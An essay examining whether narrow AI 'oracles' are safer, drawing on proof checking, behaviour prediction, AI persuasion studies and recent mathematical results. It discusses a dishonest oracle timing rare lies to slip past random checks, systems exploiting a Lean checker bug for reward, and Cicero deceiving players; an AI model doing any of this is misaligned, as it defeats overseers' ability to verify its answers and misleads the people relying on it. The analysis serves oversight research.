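An AI might exploit a flaw in a proof checker without planning to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that systems trained by trial and error will exploit any loophole that earns a reward. They describe an older bug that let the proof checker Lean report success without a complete proof. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug.

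Using several checkers makes it harder to get a false proof accepted. Lean's developers encourage people to write independent kernels because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. This approach can still fail, as in the Collatz case, where two checkers accepted the same invalid proof because of different bugs. But each additional checker forces a dishonest oracle to find another bug, and the operators can keep some of the checkers secret from it.

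### Random checks

Many technical answers come without a proof. Testing a wing design may take a week in a wind tunnel, so the operators can't test every design. *Thinking inside the box* suggests checking some answers at random.

Suppose operators check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the oracle's true error rate is *e*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.3%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That is a good record for an honest oracle, although it still allows for up to 300 wrong answers in 100,000.

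A dishonest oracle may need to lie only once. If it tells a single decisive lie in 100,000 answers and the operators check 1,000 of them at random, they have a 1% chance of catching the lie. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to check 95,000 answers. Random checks work much better against frequent lies. If 100 of the 100,000 answers were lies, checking 1,000 would catch at least one lie about 63% of the time. With 300 lies, it would do so about 95% of the time.

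These figures assume that a check always detects a lie. If a wind tunnel reveals only half of all subtle flaws, the 1% chance of catching a lie falls to 0.5%. They also assume that the oracle can't predict which answers people will check. An oracle that knew its operators' habits could lie when they were least likely to check, so it also helps if the oracle is ignorant of people.

Operators can do better by checking the answers that matter most. If 500 of the 100,000 answers concern bridges, engineers can check all 500 and sample from the rest. The oracle could then lie undetected only on less important questions, as long as people can recognise the important ones. Automatic checking helps even more, since a proof checker or a quick multiplication can check every answer instead of only a sample.

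### Correct answers in the wrong hands

A perfect checker would still approve a correct answer that was dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. If an oracle could easily factorise a 600-digit number, anyone could check its answer by multiplying the factors, and the oracle's owner could use them to read other people's messages.

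Even the provability oracle could reveal this. Its owner could ask whether 3,233 has a factor between 2 and 29, keep halving the range, and find the factor 53 after at most six answers. A 600-digit number would take about a thousand answers. Because each answer would have a proof, the oracle would have no influence over what its owner learned, but the owner could still do great harm.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a model for finding new medicines had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. The model was narrow in just the way proposed in the 2012 argument. It contained information about molecules but none about people, and it had no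 aims of its own. Limiting it to drug discovery didn't exclude poisons, because the study of how molecules affect the body covers both medicines and poisons.

The risk from models that design proteins or genetic sequences is harder to judge. A design harms nobody until someone makes it and finds that it works, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. These requirements are a serious obstacle for an amateur but a much smaller one for a government weapons programme. Some developers take the risk seriously enough to exclude data on viruses that infect people from their models' training.

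It isn't always possible to share the useful part of an answer without the dangerous part, as Mattsson and colleagues proved for one class of games. Engineers who ask where a dam is weakest need the same answer as someone who wants to destroy it.

Limiting an oracle's domain mainly protects people from the oracle's own aims, if it has any. How well it protects against people misusing the oracle depends on the domain. An oracle limited to bridges can't help anyone design a poison or break a code, so the limit removes most kinds of misuse. An oracle limited to toxic chemicals can't help anyone break a code either, but it may be more dangerous in the wrong hands than many systems with much broader knowledge. *Thinking inside the box* treats technical questions as the safer kind, but that category is too broad to be much help in preventing misuse.

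The other safeguard is to control who may ask. The operators of a chemistry oracle could check users' identities, keep records and require a second person to approve certain questions. They could also filter the questions. A filter is poor evidence that an oracle is narrow, but it is better suited to preventing misuse, because it has to withstand only the user's attempts to evade it, not the oracle's. However, a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, so the operators also need to know something about the person asking.

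These rules don't restrain an owner who can switch them off. Neither does narrowing the oracle, but the owner of a bridge oracle has far less power to abuse than the owner of a general one.

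## Whether questions about people require general intelligence

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that anyone could build an economics oracle as narrow as a bridge oracle, which covers one subject and offers little scope for abuse outside it. This is because they think the problems of human-centred fields, and of understanding language, are probably AI-complete.

This claim dates from 2012, before most of the relevant evidence existed. Since then, researchers have built systems, some of them very narrow, that predict people's choices, negotiate with people and change their minds.

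### Where "AI-complete" comes from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", from the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving every other problem in NP.

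Mathematicians prove this with *reductions*, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. Suppose someone wants to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She can turn this into a timetabling problem by making each country an exam and each border a student who has to sit both countries' exams. If a program can fit the exams into three time slots without a clash, she can assign a colour to each slot and give each country the colour of its exam's slot. If no such timetable exists, the map can't be coloured this way. So anyone who could solve every timetabling problem quickly could also quickly solve every map-colouring problem of this kind.

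People call a problem "AI-complete" when they believe only a general intelligence could solve it, such as understanding language or coping with unexpected events in the real world. They have no proofs that these problems reduce to one another. A reduction needs an exact statement of both problems, and nobody has an exact statement of "economics" or "politics". Nobody has a method for turning every engineering problem into a marketing problem and then turning the answer back, either. Calling economics AI-complete is therefore a prediction that a machine would need general intelligence to do economics well, and evidence can count against that prediction.

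Computer vision shows how predictions that a task requires general intelligence can go wrong. Researchers used to consider it AI-complete, and websites used distorted letters to keep out automated programs. Systems that learn only from pictures can now read such letters and recognise objects, though they can't do much else. Working out why a woman in a photograph is running may still require general intelligence. All these tasks count as computer vision, so the term is too vague for us to say whether the field as a whole requires general intelligence.

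### From economics to every other subject

The 2012 inference is that an oracle able to advance human-centred fields such as economics and politics would be general. These fields deal with whatever people deal with, so their questions can be almost as varied as human problems themselves. An oracle that could advance them would therefore be able to solve almost any human problem well.

An informal reduction suggests that answering questions about people requires general intelligence. Suppose an oracle could answer any question in economics, and a chemist wants to know whether her new battery will work. She could ask what shares in a company that owned only the battery's patent would be worth in ten years. To answer well, the oracle would need to know enough chemistry to judge the battery. A similar question about a drug company would require knowledge of medicine. An oracle that could predict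 anything a person might write would need equally broad knowledge, since nobody can reliably predict the next line of a mathematician's proof without understanding the mathematics.

The reduction shows that an oracle able to answer any question in economics would be general, but a useful economics oracle might handle only a few kinds of question. For example, forecasting next week's demand for bread from past sales is economics, and an oracle that did this would be useful to a baker even if it couldn't value the battery company.

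The 2012 paper also claims that even an informative reply in ordinary language requires human concepts, because the oracle has to judge what counts as informative. If an engineer asks why a bridge collapsed, "gravity" is true but useless. "The bolts on the north side had rusted" is better because she already knows about gravity and can do something about bolts. To choose that answer, the oracle needs some idea of what she knows and what she can change.

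This would apply to a fluid-dynamics oracle as much as to an economics oracle if both replied in English, which gives developers a reason to make technical oracles reply in numbers or formal expressions, as computer algebra systems do. But an oracle can have some human concepts without having every human ability. A program might learn from a few thousand accident reports which causes engineers find informative, and still be unable to run an election campaign.

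### How machines learned language

The prediction has held up best for language. Companies trained large models on text about nearly everything to build machines that converse well, and the same models write software and solve mathematical problems. Every well-known system that understands ordinary language this well can also do many other things.

No narrow system yet understands language as well as broadly trained ones do. We would expect this if language were AI-complete, but also if broad training were simply the cheapest method. Text about every subject is plentiful, and a company that trains on all of it gets the other abilities whether or not language requires them. To find out whether broad training is necessary, somebody would have to try hard to build a narrow system that understood language equally well. Companies have had little commercial reason to try, so the absence of such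 a system is only moderate evidence that it's impossible.

### Predicting what people will choose

Recommender systems are the most familiar counterexample. Many give each user and each film a short list of numbers, and adjust the numbers until they roughly reproduce the ratings that people have already given. To predict a new rating, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. With invented numbers, if a user's list is (0.9, −0.2) and a film's list is (0.8, 0.5), the prediction is

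0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = 0.62

stars above average. The program has no information about what a film is, but it can still predict tastes well enough to be valuable. Predicting what customers will like is also a central task in marketing.

Experiments in psychology provide clearer evidence that some questions about people can be answered without general intelligence. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes networks that predict the choices of individual people and animals as they learn which options bring rewards. Many of the networks had only one to four units, the processing elements that make up a network. Across six tasks, they predicted choices better than psychologists' classical models.

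*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a much larger system for predicting choices. Centaur is Meta's general language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The researchers trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

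Each model's score was the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice about a 64% chance, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. It also did better on a familiar game with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships.

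Like the medical model based on Gemma, Centaur is a general model whose last stage of training used specialised data. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to only 0.15% of the original model's, and Binz and colleagues found that its scores on general benchmarks held steady or improved. Its success therefore provides little evidence about whether a narrow system could do the same job.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, come closer to testing this. They trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. Size hardly mattered when the models predicted the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur, as long as the fine-tuning added enough adjustable parameters.

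Model size mattered much more in 18 experiments that weren't in the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on the new ones. Only three of the fourteen models beat a 14-billion-parameter language model with no special training on people's choices.

Even the smallest of these models began as a general language model, so size is an imperfect measure of generality. Still, the results fit the distinction between answering some questions about people and answering any question about them. A modest system can predict people in situations like those it has seen, but more capable models have a clear advantage in new ones.

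### Does Centaur understand people?

Some critics think Centaur makes its predictions without understanding the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the record of past choices, it still beat the specialised models in two of the tasks. They suspect that it relies on statistical cues, such as how often people repeat their last choice. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised the same suspicion earlier.

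Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly worse without the proper instructions, so it was using some of their information. Oh and Gobet tested the criticism further on their own, smaller models. They kept the layout of each experiment's text but replaced the details of what participants saw and what results they got with generic wording. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned from fine-tuning and left them doing worse than chance. Models that relied only on past choices would have done much better.

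Another criticism is that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving as they would. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds of a game and repeats their previous choice in 95 of them. A program that always predicts a repeat will be right about 95% of the time. But if the program plays the game itself, it will make the same choice in every round, whereas the person sometimes switched.

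*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with Centaur. Centaur played a game in which one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People usually notice and switch within several rounds, but in some runs Centaur never did. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and also behaved more like people.

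Binz and colleagues had reported more humanlike behaviour in their own simulations, including one of a game that tests when people explore unfamiliar options, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not behave like people in that same game. So it's unclear how well Centaur can simulate people even in familiar tasks. A government considering a new tax would want an economics oracle to predict how people would respond to something they haven't experienced. A system that needs each person's last choice to predict the next one can't help much with that.

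### Negotiating in *Diplomacy*

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, dealt with people directly. It played *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players control rival European powers. They negotiate, then move at the same time, so anyone can promise to help a neighbour and attack instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes Cicero as a 2.7-billion-parameter language model combined with planning algorithms. Its developers trained it extensively on data from human players, and it reached human-level performance.

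Cicero shows that a narrow system can win a game that involves negotiation, which is less impressive than mastering negotiation itself. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined Cicero's messages as well as its moves and concluded that it played strategically but had yet to prove effective at communication. Its victories came mainly from good strategy, which can win the game without much persuasion. The game also has fixed rules and a small set of possible moves, whereas someone negotiating a peace treaty might have to deal with fishing rights one day and prisoners the next.

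### Changing people's minds

AI systems have done better at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. For comparison, others chatted about a neutral subject.

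The AI models moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6, though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them and still trailed by 4.1 points.

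In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p.

After a median of ten months, the AI models' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect by then. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a stranger who receives an unwanted political message may stop reading long before the typical 14 minutes.

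All the AI persuaders were general models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the experiments can't show whether persuasion requires generality. But their success seems to have depended partly on the length and speed of their replies. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims generally changed people's minds more.

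A model that argues about many policies needs many claims about each, which favours broad knowledge. But a campaign group that cares about only one policy could give a narrow system thousands of claims about it and leave out everything else. The system would still need enough skill with language to choose a suitable claim and respond to objections, and nobody knows how far developers could reduce its other abilities.

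*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, so a larger general model had some advantage, but special training could make up for a difference in size.

In its ordinary form, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed people's ratings by about 6 points. The researchers then had it write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect to about 9 points, roughly the same as for a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the small model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

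This system was built from general-purpose models. The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more than 56,000 conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B had learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text before anyone tried to make it persuasive. The experiment shows that persuasion doesn't require the largest models, but not that a system with little general ability could persuade people in conversation.

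In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, who found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. If the 2025 estimate is right, a persuader may need only a general idea of what people find convincing, so developers may not be able to make a system harmless by hiding personal details from it.

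### Performing a task and advancing a field

The 2012 claim is about oracles that can *advance* human-centred fields, whereas most of these systems only perform tasks in them. A recommender can pick films for a customer without providing a theory of taste. Pirolli (2025) makes a similar complaint about Centaur in *Not Even Wrong*. He thinks it leads towards a model of human behaviour without cognition, when psychologists want to know how the mind produces the behaviour.

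Binz and colleagues give an example of how a predictor can still help advance psychology. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break a tie.

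The researchers turned this into a formula, which explained the choices better than three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. So they replaced the strict tie-breaking rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. People could still understand the new formula, and it scored 71.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, down from 181.7 and slightly better than Centaur's 72.5.

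The researchers used Centaur to find where their theory was wrong, but the ideas came from them and from a general model. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also gives systems like Centaur a limited role. These systems could simulate behaviour once someone has specified a task, and other parts of the process would turn the data into theories.

This lends some support to the 2012 claim, since advancing psychology took more than a good predictor. But advancing a technical field such as fluid dynamics also takes more, because someone has to decide which problems matter and notice when an idea from another subject might help. The 2012 argument compares an oracle that *deals with* the Navier–Stokes equations with one that *advances* economics, which is a much harder job. Both oracles could be narrow if they only had to answer a fixed kind of question, and both might have to be general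 if they had to advance their fields without help.

The fields still differ because people change in ways that fluids don't. Shoppers may behave differently after a new law or a frightening news story, or even because they have heard a forecast. A narrow economics oracle would therefore meet unfamiliar situations more often than a narrow fluid-dynamics oracle would, and Oh and Gobet found that larger models had the advantage in such situations. The economics oracle might work well for years and then fail in a financial crisis, when people needed it most.

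### Dangerous without being general

The 2012 passage treats oracles for human-centred fields as both general and dangerous, but a narrow one could be dangerous too.

A program could choose which of 20 human-written political messages to send to each voter, using only the voter's age, district and record of past clicks. It couldn't hold a conversation or explain the election. But if its choices won over an extra 0.5% of 4 million voters, its owner would gain 20,000 votes, which could decide a close race. These numbers are invented, and a real program might achieve much less. The example shows only that a system with one narrow skill can have a large effect on people if it reaches enough of them.

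Narrow systems can also deceive. *AI Deception* (2023) lists cases in which Cicero broke agreements with human players and made a commitment it was never going to keep. After a technical fault stopped it from playing for ten minutes, it explained its absence with a lie about a girlfriend. Cicero's deception had little effect outside the game, but a narrow system that negotiated loans or insurance claims could do real damage by deceiving people.

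Persuasive systems may mislead people even without instructions to lie. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to rely on facts and evidence, which was the most persuasive approach, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. If a narrow persuader were rewarded for changing minds, its training would not favor true claims over false ones that worked equally well.

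General ability adds other dangers. The message-selecting program can't use its influence to get more computing power or hide a flaw in a chip, because it can't plan either. A general oracle with the same persuasive skill might be able to do both. A narrow persuader is therefore probably less dangerous than a general one, but it is far from harmless, unlike the specialist in the Navier–Stokes example. Inspectors who tested oracles only for general intelligence would readily approve the message-selecting program.

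## Whether the best technical oracle can be a narrow one

The fourth premise of the argument for limited domains is that a narrow oracle can be good enough to be worth having. A narrow system that works with people can be dangerous, but the drawback of a narrow technical system might be that nobody wants it. There was little evidence either way in 2012. Since then, researchers have applied both narrow and general AI to the Navier–Stokes equations, which the 2012 paper gave as an example of a safe subject.

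### Three ways to work on the Navier–Stokes equations

For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f* and ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure divided by its density, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to every small piece of fluid. The second requires as much fluid to leave any region as enters it.

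Engineers mostly use numerical solvers, which divide space into small cells and time into short steps. At each step, a typical solver estimates the new velocities from the old ones and then finds the pressures that keep fluid from piling up in any cell. Claeys (2026) explains that these two operations account for most of the computation in most such programs when they simulate turbulence in detail, and investigates how far a neural network can replace them. The amount of computation rises steeply with the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity. The number of cells needed to capture every eddy grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number requires about 180 times as many cells.

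A flow solver contains information only about the flow, and engineers already trust such programs when they design aircraft. This is the clearest evidence for the fourth premise.

Neural networks can help with the harder question of whether the equations ever break down. A *singularity*, or blowup, is a point where a solution that began smoothly becomes infinite in a finite time. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), by Google DeepMind and academic partners, reports the first systematic discovery of new families of unstable singularities in fluid equations. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that an unstable singularity needs extremely precise conditions. Like a pencil balanced on its point, it is lost at the slightest disturbance, so an ordinary simulation will usually miss it.

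The researchers looked for flows that keep the same shape while they shrink and speed up. Under the scaling of the Navier–Stokes equations, when such a flow is a tenth as wide, it moves ten times as fast and has a hundredth of its original time left before it collapses. Searching for the shape directly avoids simulating the collapse. The network takes a position and gives the velocity there, and training adjusts it until its output satisfies the equations as closely as possible. Training requires no text or examples. The resulting network represents one solution to one set of equations, so it contains even less information about the rest of the world than AlphaFold does.

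This work studied simpler equations related to the Navier–Stokes equations, including those for flow through porous rock. It didn't find a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. Mathematicians expect any singularity in the full equations, without walls, to be unstable, so the method was a plausible step towards finding one. But people had to choose the equations, decide what kind of shape to look for and work out how to turn an approximate answer into a proof.

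The third system is the internal OpenAI model behind the proof announced in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran the model as thousands of agents that could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and message one another. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of around 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

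OpenAI's account doesn't cover what else the model can do, but the company tried it on every open Millennium Prize problem, and Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a large language model. So it is almost certainly a general system that has learned a great deal about people from its training text. The only one of the three systems that produced a proof is also the only one that might be able to write a good campaign speech.

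### What the proof settled

OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully chosen outside force. It appears to satisfy one of the options in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem, which carries a $1 million prize. But most specialists wanted to know what happens with no outside force. Howlett reports that three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method can't be used to answer that question, because the blowup disappears when the force is removed.

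Howlett says that the model found a loophole in the wording. That may overstate the model's role, because OpenAI's staff had assigned the versions with a force to some of the groups. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had also already spent several years developing a method for building a special force.

In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used AI heavily, announced a blowup without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy as one that mathematicians had thought might work. The strategy is to calculate an approximate solution that repeats its shape each time it shrinks by a certain factor, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

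The second proof is less settled than the announcement suggested. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) added that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still refers to "claims" and announces no prize.

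Even if both proofs hold up, they don't show that general AI is now the best tool for all of fluid dynamics. A shipbuilder can't get a drag figure from a proof that a fluid could reach infinite speed. The November strategy also starts with the kind of calculation that narrow software does well. Buckmaster had also worked on *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), which uses networks to calculate such solutions about as precisely as a computer's arithmetic allows. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026), by other researchers, looks for singularities without networks, using numerical methods that adapt to the solution.

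A narrow system can answer questions with a fixed form very well, such as how much drag a given hull will have. General systems have done best on problems where somebody has to decide what to calculate and why it would help.

### Proteins and weather

Other sciences have produced excellent narrow systems for questions with a fixed form. AlphaFold 2 won an international test of protein-structure prediction in 2020 by a wide margin. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It is broader than AlphaFold 2, but only within chemistry and biology.

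Weather forecasting followed a similar course. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records. It uses two recent states of the global atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, and repeats this step until the forecast covers ten days. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 test measures. In 2024, GenCast, which gives a range of possible forecasts, beat the leading conventional system of that kind on about 97% of 1,320 measures.

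General language models have no obvious advantage in either field. The records are numerical and plentiful, and anyone can score a forecast the next day. Training on novels and newspapers wouldn't help a model calculate tomorrow's air pressure over Iceland. A general agent that needed the pressure would do better to run a weather model than to work it out in words.

These systems therefore support the fourth premise only for people who know what to ask. A farmer can't decide whether to harvest early from GraphCast's forecasts alone, since that also depends on the crop, the workers and the price of grain.

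### Mathematics

Mathematics should suit a narrow oracle even better, because it needs no measurements and a computer can check the proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is close to such an oracle. It works in the proof language Lean, and its developers first trained its language model on computer code and mathematical text. It may have learned a little about people from programmers' comments, but it can neither accept nor answer a question about politics.

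According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's general model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof trained on a collection that grew to some 80 million formal problems. When a theorem is very hard, AlphaProof trains further on variants of it until it has learned enough to attempt the original. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean, and some of the proofs took days.

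A version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard a year later. It read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. Developers have since used general models even when they wanted a specialist. For example, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes training Nemotron, Nvidia's family of language models, for Olympiad mathematics.

General models pulled further ahead in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that the company called it a general-purpose reasoning model and said the result showed that such systems can combine ideas from distant areas. OpenAI was describing its own product, so this is weak evidence about how much the breadth mattered. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic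 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in a single OpenAI release in October.

In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Anthropic's general model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified both the formal statement and the proof the next day, though mathematicians don't yet understand the argument. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of them in mathematics he hadn't mastered.

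No narrow system has a comparable record, but the comparison isn't fair. AlphaProof's Olympiad result dates from 2024, and the general models of 2026 used far more computing power. Nobody has published a test that gives a mathematics-only model and a general one the same amount of computing power. The general models also had help from people, who chose the problems and sometimes the methods.

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, general models' mathematical skill may owe little to everything else they know, and a developer could leave much of the rest out of a narrow oracle. A general model's success in mathematics doesn't show that its breadth caused the success.

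### What breadth adds

One way breadth could help a technical oracle is by letting it read the literature. OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, so they probably had access to the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A numerical solver can't use a trick from a journal article until a programmer reads the article and changes the code.

Broad knowledge also helps with loosely worded questions. Suppose a factory manager asks why a pump rattles only at night. A solver needs the shape of the pump, the pressure at its inlet and the speed of its blades. A general model might first suggest checking whether the night shift closes a valve to save water, since low pressure at the inlet can make vapour bubbles form and collapse. That suggestion draws on fluid dynamics and on some idea of how factories run. An engineer who visited the factory could make the same suggestion and then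 test it with the solver.

A third advantage is transfer, where training in one field improves performance in another. The evidence for this is mixed. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared language models trained on text alone with models also trained on computer code. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for general knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to the text-only models.

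But for a narrow oracle, the important question is whether ordinary text improves technical skill, and Aryabumi and colleagues studied the reverse. DeepSeekMath (2024) came closer to testing this. One small model was trained first on code and another on general text, and then both were trained on mathematics. The model that started with code did somewhat better at mathematics, so in this experiment a neighbouring technical subject was more useful than general text.

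Later stages of training can give different results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone. Versions that learned by trial and error also improved in other fields, while those that learned by imitating worked answers often lost general ability. The medical version of Gemma, which improved more on science questions than on mathematics, fits this uneven pattern.

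Transfer also occurs in systems that learn no language. Developers trained Poseidon (2024), a neural network, on two families of fluid equations and then adapted it to 15 other tasks, some with quite different physics. It generally needed far fewer examples than networks trained from scratch. Microsoft similarly trained its weather model Aurora (2025) on many kinds of atmospheric data, then adapted it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of storms.

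A developer could use these results to build an oracle that knows many technical subjects but little about people. It would learn mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, and could read technical papers once the developer had removed as much information as possible about their authors and readers. This resembles Hubinger's STEM AI and raises the same worry that a very capable version might work out what it wasn't taught about people. It would lose less performance than an oracle that knew only fluid dynamics, though how much less is unknown. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and transfer may increase with model size.

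### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a narrow oracle could match a general one at answering questions, people might prefer a system that does more than answer. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent has an economic advantage because it can act on its conclusions without waiting for a person. Gwern also makes the less obvious claim that an agent will be better at reaching conclusions, because it can choose what to study, how long to think, which programs to run and what new data to collect.

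A system that can choose its own simulations could need far fewer of them. Suppose an engineer wants to know the speed at which the flow in a pipe becomes turbulent, to within one unit on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A tool that learns from evenly spaced simulations needs about 1,000 of them. A system that can choose its own needs about ten, because it can start at 500, discard the half of the range that can't contain the answer, and repeat.

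Choosing simulations isn't dangerous in itself. Like a chess program's search, it covers only a limited set of possibilities, and the system could still answer a single question and stop. An agent can also be narrow. AlphaProof chooses its own steps and practises on problem variants it generates, which gives it several of the advantages Gwern describes, but it acts only inside Lean. Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to confining a system to answers than to confining it to a field, because some of the actions that would help it most, such as searching the internet or ordering an experiment, lie outside its box.

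One reply to this is the model of comprehensive AI services that Drexler described in 2019. He argues that AI is valuable for the services it provides, and that diverse services call for diverse abilities. One system might design a wing, another test it and a third look for faults in the test. Drexler thinks developers can best build broad abilities by combining focused ones. When a new need arises, they can use a service that develops new services. No single agent needs all the abilities or a goal of its own, and separate systems can compete and check one another's work.

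A general model can help people build a narrow oracle that then works without it. AlphaProof is a small example. Gemini helped produce its training problems, but the finished system doesn't need Gemini to prove a theorem.

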